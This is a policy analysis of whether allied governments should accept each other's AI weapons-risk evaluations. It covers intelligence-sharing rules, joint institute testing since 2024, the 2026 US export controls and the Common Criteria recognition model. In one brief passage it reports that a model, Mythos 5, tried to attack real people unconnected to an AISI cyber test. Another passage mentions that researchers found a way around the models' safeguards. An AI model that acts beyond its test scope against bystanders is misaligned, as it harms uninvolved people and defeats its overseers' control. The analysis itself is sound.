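Sharing of cyber intelligence follows Five Eyes membership more closely, because the group's cooperation grew out of a postwar British-American agreement on intercepting communications. The group also issues joint assessments. In June 2026 it warned that AI capable of supercharging cyberattacks was months from public release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*).

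American law has no equivalent of Restricted Data for biological and chemical weapons. The ordinary classification rules apply, so officials can in principle share secrets with any country that has a suitable security agreement. Much of the underlying science is public, and more than 40 governments coordinate export controls on the relevant materials and equipment through the Australia Group. All this makes wider sharing possible, but governments may still not share their most sensitive biological and chemical knowledge widely.

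| Domain | Main rule for American secrets | States covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Atomic Energy Act, which requires an agreement for cooperation | Britain most fully, under the 1958 agreement; other NATO members for some ATOMAL information |
| Cyber | Intelligence disclosure rules and release markings | Mainly the Five Eyes; others case by case |
| Biological and chemical | Ordinary classification rules and security agreements | No fixed group; potentially any of the roughly 72 countries with an agreement |

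Full recognition covers every weapons domain, but Britain is the only ally that could expect to see most of the American evidence in all of them. Australia and New Zealand would have to accept American nuclear findings largely on trust. This may not justify putting them in a lower tier, because recognition and access to evidence are separate decisions. But their legislatures ought to know they would be agreeing to act on conclusions their own experts can't check.

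### What AI institutes could safely share

Governments developed these rules mainly for military plans, weapons and intelligence reports, so the rules offer little guidance on which parts of an AI evaluation need protection. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed deciding this by asking whether each kind of information includes a company's proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

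Thurnherr's "No Brainers" are what the British and American institutes should share with the whole international network by default. They include evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute, and software such as AISI's Inspect testing platform. "Gray Area" information needs case-by-case decisions and includes detailed test methods, forecasts of future risks, and test results for models that are already public. "High Trust" information includes test results for unreleased models, access to those models, their weights, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. Thurnherr would keep it from the network for now, though the institutes might still share it with some trusted allies.

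A leak can cause harm in ways that aren't obvious. An elicitation method that helps evaluators draw out a model's dangerous abilities would help an attacker do the same. Test results could lead a hostile group to an approach it would otherwise have ignored, and a forecast that a model will be good for a particular kind of misuse gives criminals a reason to seek access to that model. After a leak, developers might also give the evaluator less information, unless the law requires them to cooperate.

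In Thurnherr's scheme, the results of a pre-release test move from High Trust to the Gray Area once the model is public. This suits commercial secrets, which lose some of their value when anyone can try the product, but it is a poor fit for adverse weapons findings. Few people can use Heron before its release, but afterward attackers who learn that it helps with nerve agents would know which model to choose. The finding may therefore need more protection after release, at least until the developer fixes or withdraws the model. Thurnherr acknowledged that her categories were broad and that results on some topics could be much more sensitive than others.

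Almost everything an ally would need to check a weapons finding is in the Gray Area or High Trust categories. Institutes can share their standards and software freely, which helps others run similar tests, but an ally can't use them to tell whether CAISI was right about Heron.

### International bodies that keep secrets

Governments could give their evidence to an international body that keeps it secret and publishes only a conclusion, instead of exchanging files. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson explain why this can work in *Secrets in Global Governance*. A state that catches another breaking a rule often wants to expose it, but doing so may reveal how it found out, which would help the culprit hide better. After the United States publicized its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba, the Soviets would know exactly which mistakes to avoid, according to a 1963 American memo.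 In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons program, but kept them to itself.

Carnegie and Carson compare a suitable international body to a bank vault. A state shows its evidence to a few of the body's officials, who assess it and announce their conclusions. The body needs good security and a reputation for impartial technical judgment. Telling only friendly governments is often not enough, because other governments may be the ones that need persuading. For example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a suspected nuclear program but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

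To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and analyzed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to a summary by PoliSciData, when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing matters most for AI. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to better protection of intelligence alone, because the IAEA's inspectors also gained wider powers in the 1990s. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concluded that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors but critical to effective verification of arms control agreements.

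Some of this applies well to AI. Governments have similar reasons to hold back threat intelligence and test questions, and the theory also applies to company secrets. In a trade dispute with the European Union, South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' costs, and nobody could tell whether it was protecting its companies or hiding a violation. A state that refused to share its evaluation of a national champion's model would leave its allies with the same doubt.

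In the nuclear cases, one state accuses another of breaking a rule, and inspectors can then seek access to the site. An AI weapons-risk finding, by contrast, usually concerns a company's product, and an international body could check it only if the developer or its home state let that body run the model.

Carnegie and Carson don't think the protection of shared secrets has to be perfect. An official at one international organization told them that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, yet the arrangement was still useful. Governments would probably be less willing to tolerate leaks of test questions that could help a terrorist. For those questions, a small joint office with cleared experts from the closest allies seems more realistic than a worldwide body. Carnegie and Carson found that small organizations with narrow functions tend to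 handle secrets more securely. But the office would be less credible to countries outside the group, which would have less reason to think it impartial.

### Good security and wrong answers

A state that keeps its allies' secrets can still be wrong. In 2002 and 2003 the United States and Britain, exceptionally close intelligence partners, both told the public that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Investigators later found no stockpiles. Some of the most alarming claims, about mobile biological laboratories, came largely from an Iraqi defector in Germany code-named Curveball. German intelligence passed on his reports but protected him as a source by refusing American requests to interview him, which made the error harder to catch. He later admitted that he had invented the story.

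This is only one case, and intelligence sharing can't explain all of it, since governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had such weapons. Canada's analysts saw much of the same allied reporting and were more skeptical, so Five Eyes membership didn't make the mistake inevitable. Having its own people to assess what its allies sent helped Canada.

CSIS (2025) credits the Five Eyes with better intelligence collection and analysis, and warns that allies whose plans rest on different assessments may find it harder to cooperate in a crisis. Both points are reasonable, but allies that are too eager to agree lose one of their best ways of noticing a mistake.

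AI evaluators could create the same problem by using each other's tests. Suppose an evaluator misses 20 of every 100 dangerous models. If a second evaluator is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, only 4 will get past both. Now suppose they share their questions, and 10 of the 20 misses occur because the questions don't cover the dangerous skill. Both evaluators will miss those 10, plus about 1 more by chance, so about 11 will get through even though the evaluators seem to confirm each other. If the second evaluator simply recognizes the first one's clean findings, all 20 will get through.

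Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" for this reason and thinks that several institutes should scrutinize some methods and results. *Looking ahead* suggests that the British and European bodies interpret results separately when they are unsure of the methods. Close allies could go further by each writing some of their own questions and retesting a random sample of the others' clean findings. They would do both before reading the others' files, because someone who has read an ally's file will tend to look where the ally looked.

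Shared threat intelligence is harder to replace, since few countries have much of their own. Allies could at least record which reports each finding depends on, so that nobody counts two findings based on the same defector as independent confirmation.

### An ally with only the conclusion

Some allies will receive a verdict without the reasons for it. Suppose CAISI concludes that Heron also gives serious help to someone designing a nuclear weapon. It can explain its reasons to Britain under the 1958 agreement, but Australia gets only one line with the version number, the domain, the verdict and the words "high confidence".

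The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Australia would have the same objection to a one-line finding, but it could check a few things.

Australia could ask the developer whether CAISI tested the version that Australians are using. If Heron were public, Australian evaluators could also try it on difficult, unclassified problems in physics and engineering. Poor results would be a reason to ask CAISI more questions, but good results would prove little, because a model can be excellent at physics without being much help to a weapons designer.

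Australia could also watch what the United States does. If federal agencies were still using Heron without restrictions a month later, the warning would look odd. If Washington restricted the model at home, the finding would be more believable, because the restriction would cost an American company money. A domestic restriction would be weaker evidence if Heron came from a foreign competitor.

Britain might be able to help if Washington allowed British experts to discuss the file. But they would have reviewed CAISI's reasoning without repeating its test, so bad test questions could easily have misled them too.

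Without the evidence, Australia can't tell whether the questions measured real uplift, how hard the evaluators tried, or what a person could have done without Heron. Carnegie and Carson describe two problems with removing sensitive details from a disclosure. The recipient may not have enough information to use it, and may suspect manipulation because the sender usually has a stake in the outcome. CAISI would normally answer such doubts by showing what the model produced, but here the law prevents it.

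Australia should probably still act on the warning for a while. Taking Heron off government computers for a few weeks would be a small disruption compared with the harm that might follow if CAISI were right. A one-line clean finding deserves much less weight, because Australia couldn't tell whether the search had been thorough.

CAISI could make its one-line findings more useful without revealing the dangerous parts. If officials agreed the details were safe to release, it could put the hours of testing, the state of the safeguards, the number of tasks and how well people scored without the model above a tearline, and keep the questions and answers below it. Australia could also send CAISI unclassified questions to run on Heron before its release, then repeat them once the model was public. If the answers differed greatly, either the model had changed or something had gone wrong with CAISI's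 test.

Over several years, Australia could record how often these findings turned out to be right, using cases in which the United States later released the evidence or the model's abilities became public. The sample would be small and would probably leave out the most sensitive cases, but it would still be a better way to judge CAISI than how well the agency keeps secrets.

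## How testing among close allies has worked since 2024

Nobody has published a record of how often American weapons-risk findings turn out to be right, but there is other evidence on whether full recognition among close allies would last. Allied evaluators have run several joint tests since 2024, and in 2026 they twice lost access to some of the best American models.

### Two institutes testing separately

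In late 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Both models are weak by 2026 standards, but the way the institutes divided the work is still of interest.

The developers gave both institutes early access. Each institute ran tests using its own methods, and they published their results together. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, which are closely related to weapons risk, but the published biology tasks measured skill at ordinary research rather than at making a weapon.

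The American and British institutes got different cyber results for o1. On the American challenges, o1 beat the best older model in the comparison, but on the British ones it did no better than the best older model. Both results could be right, but a government that had promised to act on the American result could have judged o1 differently from one that had promised to act on the British result.

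Neither government had made such a promise or needed to, since each had its own access and its own results. The tests are good evidence that close allies can work side by side on unreleased models, but no evidence that either would act on a result it hadn't produced.

### Three institutes and one easy exam

The international network's first exercise, in October and November 2024, was simpler. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published, so nobody needed permission to run it. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes used three public benchmarks. One tested grade-school math, and another tested reading comprehension, including questions with no answer to see whether the model would invent one. The third tested the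 model in 14 languages.

The institutes knew that at least two of these benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. They wanted to find out whether three governments would get the same results from the same tests.

| Institute | Math score (%) | Reading score (out of 100) | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 at first) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
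| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On the math test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The institutes then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's final answers differently and allowed answers of different lengths. After they fixed this, all three scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

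The reading test scores differed instead because the institutes had deliberately written different instructions to see how much it mattered, and the Americans had spent more time improving theirs. The American score was more than nine points higher than the British one. If the threshold for calling a model dangerous had been 80, the three institutes would have tested the same model on the same questions, but only the United States would have reported it as dangerous.

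Only the Americans ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The network's members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer, which is a small argument for including Kenya.

The pilot is mildly encouraging for recognition, because three institutes needed only weeks to find and remove an error that none of them had expected. But they could do this only because they shared their code, logs and transcripts, which secrecy rules would often prevent in a weapons test. Singapore's error also made the model look weaker than it was, and a similar error in a weapons test could lead testers to clear a dangerous model.

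### What later exercises covered

In between, Singapore led an exercise on how well models' safeguards hold up in ten languages. In July 2025 the network moved on to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot eight months earlier, is not on the department's list of participants.

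The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models. One concern was that an evaluator who checks only an agent's final answer may miss the steps the agent took to reach it. This matters for cyber findings because an agent can fail at its assigned task and still do something dangerous while attempting it.

Cybersecurity is the only weapons-risk domain these exercises clearly touched on. The network does not appear to have published any joint test of how much a model would help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Members may have run such tests in secret, particularly Britain and the United States. On the public evidence, though, allies have practiced comparing results mostly on subjects where a wrong answer would do little harm.

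### The June export controls

All this joint work depended on having a model to test. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

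The letter made no exception for allies. One of its two legal grounds was a rule for keeping technology away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the license requirement for these two models applied to everyone except Americans, including British and Russian evaluators alike.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that all of them were American. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees, so a British citizen working for an exempted American power company could use Mythos 5 without a license, while British staff at AISI still needed one.

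The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, and Anthropic began working with the government to decide which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two.

Chatham House argued that shutting out allied institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. The 18-day exclusion probably caused little loss of evidence. It did more harm by showing every allied evaluator that it could lose access to a model overnight through a decision its government had no part in.

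The legal basis for the controls was also shaky. Mayer Brown called it novel to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. The next dispute showed that Washington could do without these controls, so a court ruling limiting them might not protect allies.

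### The September request

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to selected users. They are the same underlying model, except that Mythos 5.1 keeps its full abilities in cybersecurity and biology, according to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business. An evaluator looking for weapons risk would therefore want Mythos 5.1, but AISI didn't get it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without submitting it to AISI. Anthropic's announcement said that only certain American organizations had Mythos 5.1, and that the company was working with the government to add others, including foreign ones.

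In the same week, AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for its cyber abilities, so Britain still had access to at least one dangerous American model.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. In June, the office had joined in asking OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

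*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the companies had launched the models in question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before the Politico story. AISI could presumably use the public versions like any other customer, but it stood to lose time with the models before launch and, probably, access to versions with weaker safeguards.

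The request may not be the reason AISI never received Mythos 5.1. Some reports connect the two, but Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and its announcement mentioned only coordination with the government.

### Washington's reason for going first

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for reviewing new models before partners received them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first. The official also said that the developers were American companies, and that reviewing their models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

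The security argument is serious. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed those flaws, and every additional user adds some risk of theft or accident. Testing can also go wrong. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). No public account connects this to the September request, but an official who knew about the incident would have had some reason to want fewer people running such tests.

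However, the argument supports only a short head start. American and British hospitals run much of the same software, so a flaw in it endangers both, and British testers might find flaws that the Americans had missed. The argument is also much stronger for hacking than for other weapons. An agency can patch a server in a week, but a head start of a few weeks does little to protect Americans from a new pathogen.

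The argument from nationality has no such limits. If the United States goes first because the companies are American, it will keep doing so as long as American companies build the best models, whatever those models can do. It is also in a position to insist on going first. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the United States had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

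### The October reversal

The Trump administration soon dropped the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. Neither the White House nor the two companies had responded to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said on 12 October that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release, and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this.

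*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied privately for the change. The restored access also covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, which is based in London. If that report is right, American consent mattered even for a developer in Britain, because its parent company is American. A model's home state may then be the country that controls the parent company, wherever the laboratory is.

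When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He was still "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

This episode supports both optimism and pessimism about the top tier. The allies repaired the damage within three weeks of the first report, which suggests Washington saw some value in British testing, or at least in British goodwill. But a minister had to lobby for access that AISI had previously received routinely, and a less important ally might have lobbied for longer and got nothing. Three weeks is also a long time when developers release major models only weeks apart.

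### What allies have promised one another

On 25 and 26 August 2026, a few days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the home affairs and security ministers of the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), commits them to work more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models". The ministers also discussed which model characteristics might call for extra government scrutiny and shared lessons from exercises in which officials rehearsed an AI emergency.

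The communiqué had not promised British officials much, though they might understandably have felt misled a month later. It doesn't define "timely" or specify who would get access. Its stated purpose is secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity, which might mean letting a bank use a model to find holes in its own defenses. It contains no commitment to test models jointly, exchange findings or act on each other's conclusions. The ministers who agreed to it also don't run the White House office that made the September request. A recognition agreement would have to bind the whole government, or at least the offices that can tell a developer to wait.

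Agreements between pairs of allies are more detailed but no more binding on this point. Australia and Britain signed a memorandum in May 2026, when Australia was still setting up its institute. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: sharing information on risks and testing practices, doing joint research, and supporting the international network. A new institute can learn a lot this way, but Australia did not promise to act on British findings.

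Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October, the day after Narayan's announcement. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) is the only one of the three texts to use the word "recognition". The two countries will develop compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". This means agreeing on what good security looks like, perhaps so that a company following Canadian practice also satisfies British officials. The wording doesn't commit Canada to restricting Heron on the basis of an AISI finding that it is dangerous.

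Two other parts of the partnership could do more for recognition in the long run. Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels where appropriate, which would help with the secrecy problem. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations, though this is not a firm commitment. A Canadian who had spent a year inside AISI would know how far to trust its findings and could tell the Canadian government.

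All these agreements cover what allied governments control themselves, namely their staff, methods and reports. The United States does not promise in any of them that allied evaluators will have access to its companies' models by a given date.

### The closest case to recognition

In early December 2026 Britain publicly backed an American warning whose details remained secret. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and have not named the algorithms. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards.

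The British prime minister's office said it agreed with the NSA that the risk to encryption might be serious but was neither imminent nor widespread, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (3 December 2026). The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

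This has several features of recognition. An ally received an adverse finding through secret channels, endorsed it in public within days, and asked its citizens to believe something that neither government would explain. This happened less than two months after the quarrel over testing, which evidently hadn't damaged the two countries' exchange of intelligence.

But it falls short of recognition in two ways. Britain had not committed in advance to accepting the American conclusion. And the word "valid" suggests that British experts examined the American evidence and reached their own finding.

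The discovery was also unusually easy to confirm. A mathematical weakness may be very hard to find, but a competent expert can often check it once they have seen it. British codebreakers could in principle work through the argument without using the model that produced it. By contrast, AISI would need to test Heron itself to find out whether it helps an inexperienced chemist make a nerve agent.

The warning was also adverse, and Britain risked little by agreeing with it, because moving to newer encryption is sensible even if the weakness proves minor. Accepting a secret American finding that a popular model was safe would have been a much harder test.

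### Recognition in one direction

Models, and now warnings, have mostly gone from the United States to its allies. Under full recognition, both sides might formally promise to rely on each other's findings, but in nearly every case the allies would be relying on American ones.

Suppose Heron's developer gives the model to CAISI on 1 March. CAISI finishes testing on 31 March, and AISI tests the model from that day until 14 April. Recognising the American finding lets Britain act two weeks before its own testers are done. Recognising the British finding saves the United States nothing, because CAISI already has its own by then.

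The British finding would matter to Washington only if it differed from the American one. If CAISI had cleared Heron and AISI then found serious uplift, full recognition would oblige the United States to treat an American company's product as dangerous based on a foreign institute's finding. Nothing in the public record since 2024 shows whether any American administration would do that. The current administration's insistence on testing first suggests that it would prefer to rely on its own evaluators.

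Skill doesn't explain the imbalance, since Britain may have the better laboratory and still have to ask for the models. Bloomberg has described AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and CAISI had lost its permanent leader by November.

Open-weight models are the main exception. Once a developer has published a model's weights, its home state can't decide who tests it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The United States and Britain could divide the testing of such models as equals. AISI could test one while its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the other, and each could act on the other's finding. Allies that wanted to try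 real mutual recognition could begin with these models, which attackers can also download.

For closed American models, an ally would need something in return for its promise. The United States could keep its head start but limit it to, say, 30 days, after which allied evaluators would get the version of the model that CAISI had tested. If it wanted more time, it would have to explain why in writing. The ally could agree to act on adverse American findings at all times but accept clean ones only while its own evaluators had access. Otherwise, a government that had promised to trust clean American findings might be unable to test the models concerned, as Britain was in September.

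## Limited recognition for partner states

Most states that test AI models can't expect the access Britain has, let alone a promise from Washington to act on their findings. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France have evaluators in the international network. India has an institute but isn't in the network, and many EU members depend largely on the EU's AI Office. These states' findings may still be worth using within limits. A government can set those limits in several ways, some long used in cybersecurity, where more than 30 countries accept one another's product tests up to an agreed depth.

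### Ways to limit recognition

The simplest way to limit recognition is by weapons domain. Japan, for example, could accept Singapore's cyber findings but repeat its biology tests. The two countries helped lead the network's exercise on AI agents, which covered cybersecurity, so Japan has seen how Singapore tests for hacking but not how it tests for pathogen risks. Japan would have to watch for threats that cross domains, such as a hack that releases gas from a chemical plant, because each team of testers might assume the other had covered them.

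Japan could also accept findings only from tests that meet a minimum depth. A shallow test might use public multiple-choice questions. A deeper one might use questions written by experts for the test, followed by weeks of elicitation, or might compare how novices do at a harmless laboratory task with and without the model. A minimum depth makes sense for clean findings but not for adverse ones. If testers got a working attack out of a model in one afternoon, Japan doesn't need a longer test to accept that finding.

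A finding can also count for some purposes and not others. If Singapore clears Heron, Japan might skip its own test but still have a Japanese official decide whether to permit the model's release. Or it might let Singapore's finding decide the release, which is faster but leaves nobody in Japan responsible for noticing a mistake. If Singapore finds Heron dangerous, Japan could suspend it for 30 days, then lift the suspension unless its own evaluators confirm the danger.

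Another limit depends on who built the model. Evaluators are most likely to be lenient towards their own country's companies, so Japan might accept South Korean findings on American and Chinese models but reject clean findings on South Korean ones. It should still accept adverse findings on South Korean models, since South Korea has an incentive to avoid them. This rule works well for partners with few leading developers. If partners applied it to the United States, they would lose most of what they want from CAISI, which is an early verdict on American models.

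Finally, Japan could accept Singapore's findings but repeat a random sample of the tests. If Singapore had falsified four of 36 findings and Japan checked nine, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of the four was in the sample. Japan's test might still fail to expose it, and an honest mistake could look the same as a lie. But an evaluator that can't predict which findings its partner will check has a reason to do all the tests properly. Spot checks require access to the model, however, and Britain's experience in September showed that a home state can interrupt that access.

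Japan can combine these limits. For example, it might skip its own test when Singapore clears a foreign model for cyber risk after a sufficiently deep test, but still repeat a random quarter of those tests. Each condition makes a serious mistake less likely but gives officials another point to dispute when a finding arrives.

### The Common Criteria arrangement

Governments that buy firewalls, operating systems or identity cards have a similar problem, because few can test every product's security. The Common Criteria are an international standard for such tests. A manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to examine its product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, other member states accept the certificate without repeating the examination. The arrangement grew out of a 1998 agreement among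 the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany.

Security agencies run several of the certification bodies. The National Security Agency oversees the American one, and Spain's belongs to the country's intelligence service. These agencies are cautious, yet they have relied on foreign tests of commercial products for more than 25 years.

Some Common Criteria members issue certificates, and others only accept them. Before the other members recognize a country's certificates, experts from existing members watch its certification body at work. They reassess the body periodically after that. A country that only accepts certificates doesn't have to show that it can test products. Cyprus joined on those terms in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

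Whether a member issues certificates or only accepts them has little to do with how close an ally it is. India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all issue certificates. Britain stopped issuing them in 2019 and now only accepts them. China and Russia aren't members. States that would be in the middle tier for sharing intelligence are among the leading issuers here because issuing status depends on the competence of a state's certification body.

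Under Article 5 of an earlier text of the arrangement, which Common Criteria publishes, each member "should recognise applicable Common Criteria certificates authorised by any certificate authorising Participant". The wording is "should" because the arrangement isn't legally binding, so if a member ignored a certificate, its partners would be annoyed but couldn't take it to court.

### Why the members lowered the ceiling

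The Common Criteria define seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. The levels measure how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, not how secure the product is. At EAL2, the laboratory tests the product with some knowledge of its design. At EAL4, it also looks at source code, and at EAL7, the developer must support its security claims with formal mathematical methods.

For years the members recognized one another's certificates up to EAL4, according to the consultancy Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to EAL2 but kept EAL4 for products that a laboratory had tested against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements that governments, laboratories and manufacturers write together for one type of product.

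The members wanted results that were comparable, repeatable and affordable. An EAL4 examination could take a long time, produce a lot of paperwork and depend heavily on the laboratory's judgment. A protection profile for encrypted hard drives, by contrast, specifies what every laboratory must check. The experts who maintain that profile were still revising its test activities and seeking public comment in late 2025.

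A certificate above the ceiling still counts abroad, but other members recognize the deeper parts of the evaluation only up to that ceiling, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. A product that earned EAL5 at home might count as EAL2 in another member state, whose government can ask for more evidence or do more tests.

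States can likewise accept deeper findings about AI once they have agreed in detail on how to produce them. Copying the EAL2 ceiling would help much less, because it would exclude the long, expensive tests that need rare experts and secret knowledge, which are the tests states most want to avoid repeating. Partners would recognize only one another's easy tests, which they could have run themselves in a few days.

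### A deeper agreement within Europe

Under an agreement called SOG-IS, some European countries accept more from one another than the worldwide arrangement requires. The current version took effect in April 2010. According to BSI, the first signatories were Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. At the start, only five of the eight had a certification body that the others recognized, so this group also had members that accepted certificates without issuing them.

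The general recognition limit under SOG-IS is EAL4, but it is higher for two technical domains, smart cards and similar chips, and hardware with protective "security boxes". The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI can issue certificates up to EAL7 in both domains, and the other signatories recognize them. One annex to SOG-IS (2010) lists the approved certification bodies, and another sets out the technical domains.

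Smart cards are a good subject for deep recognition because European laboratories and chip makers have a lot of experience with them. They meet to compare methods of attack, keeping some details confidential, so a certifier in Madrid has a good idea of what a laboratory in Paris tried. AI evaluators could do the same for one domain at a time, starting with hacking, where they already have some practice comparing methods.

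The United States isn't in SOG-IS. Unless a protection profile applies, it only has to recognize a French EAL7 smart card at EAL2, while Finland recognizes the full result. If other states had developed a common method in some domain, an inner group for AI findings in that domain could likewise leave out the most powerful ally.

France and Germany have also limited recognition by the time spent on a test. ANSSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2022) covers only "fixed-time" evaluations, in which the laboratory has a set number of days to look for weaknesses, so each country knows roughly how much effort went into the certificates it accepts. AI evaluators could easily state how many hours they spent on elicitation, although a skilled team may achieve more than a poor one in much less time.

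European law is now replacing SOG-IS. In 2019 the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to turn SOG-IS certification into an EU scheme, which began to apply in 2025. In *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020), the industry association Eurosmart welcomed the principle that a certificate should show that a product still meets the criteria, not only that it once did. If a problem appears, the certifier suspends the certificate and withdraws it unless the manufacturer fixes the problem quickly. AI findings need to be kept current in a similar way, since a new tool or a clever prompt can make an old model more dangerous.

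### Exceptions, outsiders and failures

Members of the worldwide arrangement can refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with their laws. Article 3 also has an exception for products that will protect classified information, under which a member "may decline, in respect of that application only, to recognise a certificate". Germany, for example, could accept a Spanish certificate for a firewall in a tax office and refuse it for the same firewall on a military network.

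The exception is narrow because most firewalls protect ordinary information. Weapons-risk findings all concern national security, so a similar exception for AI could cover every finding in the scheme. A safer exception would list the uses it covers. For example, Japan might reserve the right to retest any model that its armed forces use, but accept a partner's finding when deciding whether civil servants can use the same model.

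A manufacturer's home country doesn't have to belong to either agreement. MK Smart, a Vietnamese company, makes an operating system for the chips in identity documents. Biometric Update's *MK Smart, Aventra gain high-assurance certifications for digital identity markets* reports that Spain's National Cryptologic Centre confirmed an EAL5+ certificate for it, which SOG-IS members recognize. According to a certification report on the website sec-certs, Applus Laboratories evaluated one configuration of the product and passed it. The report also gives an expiry date for recognition of the certificate.

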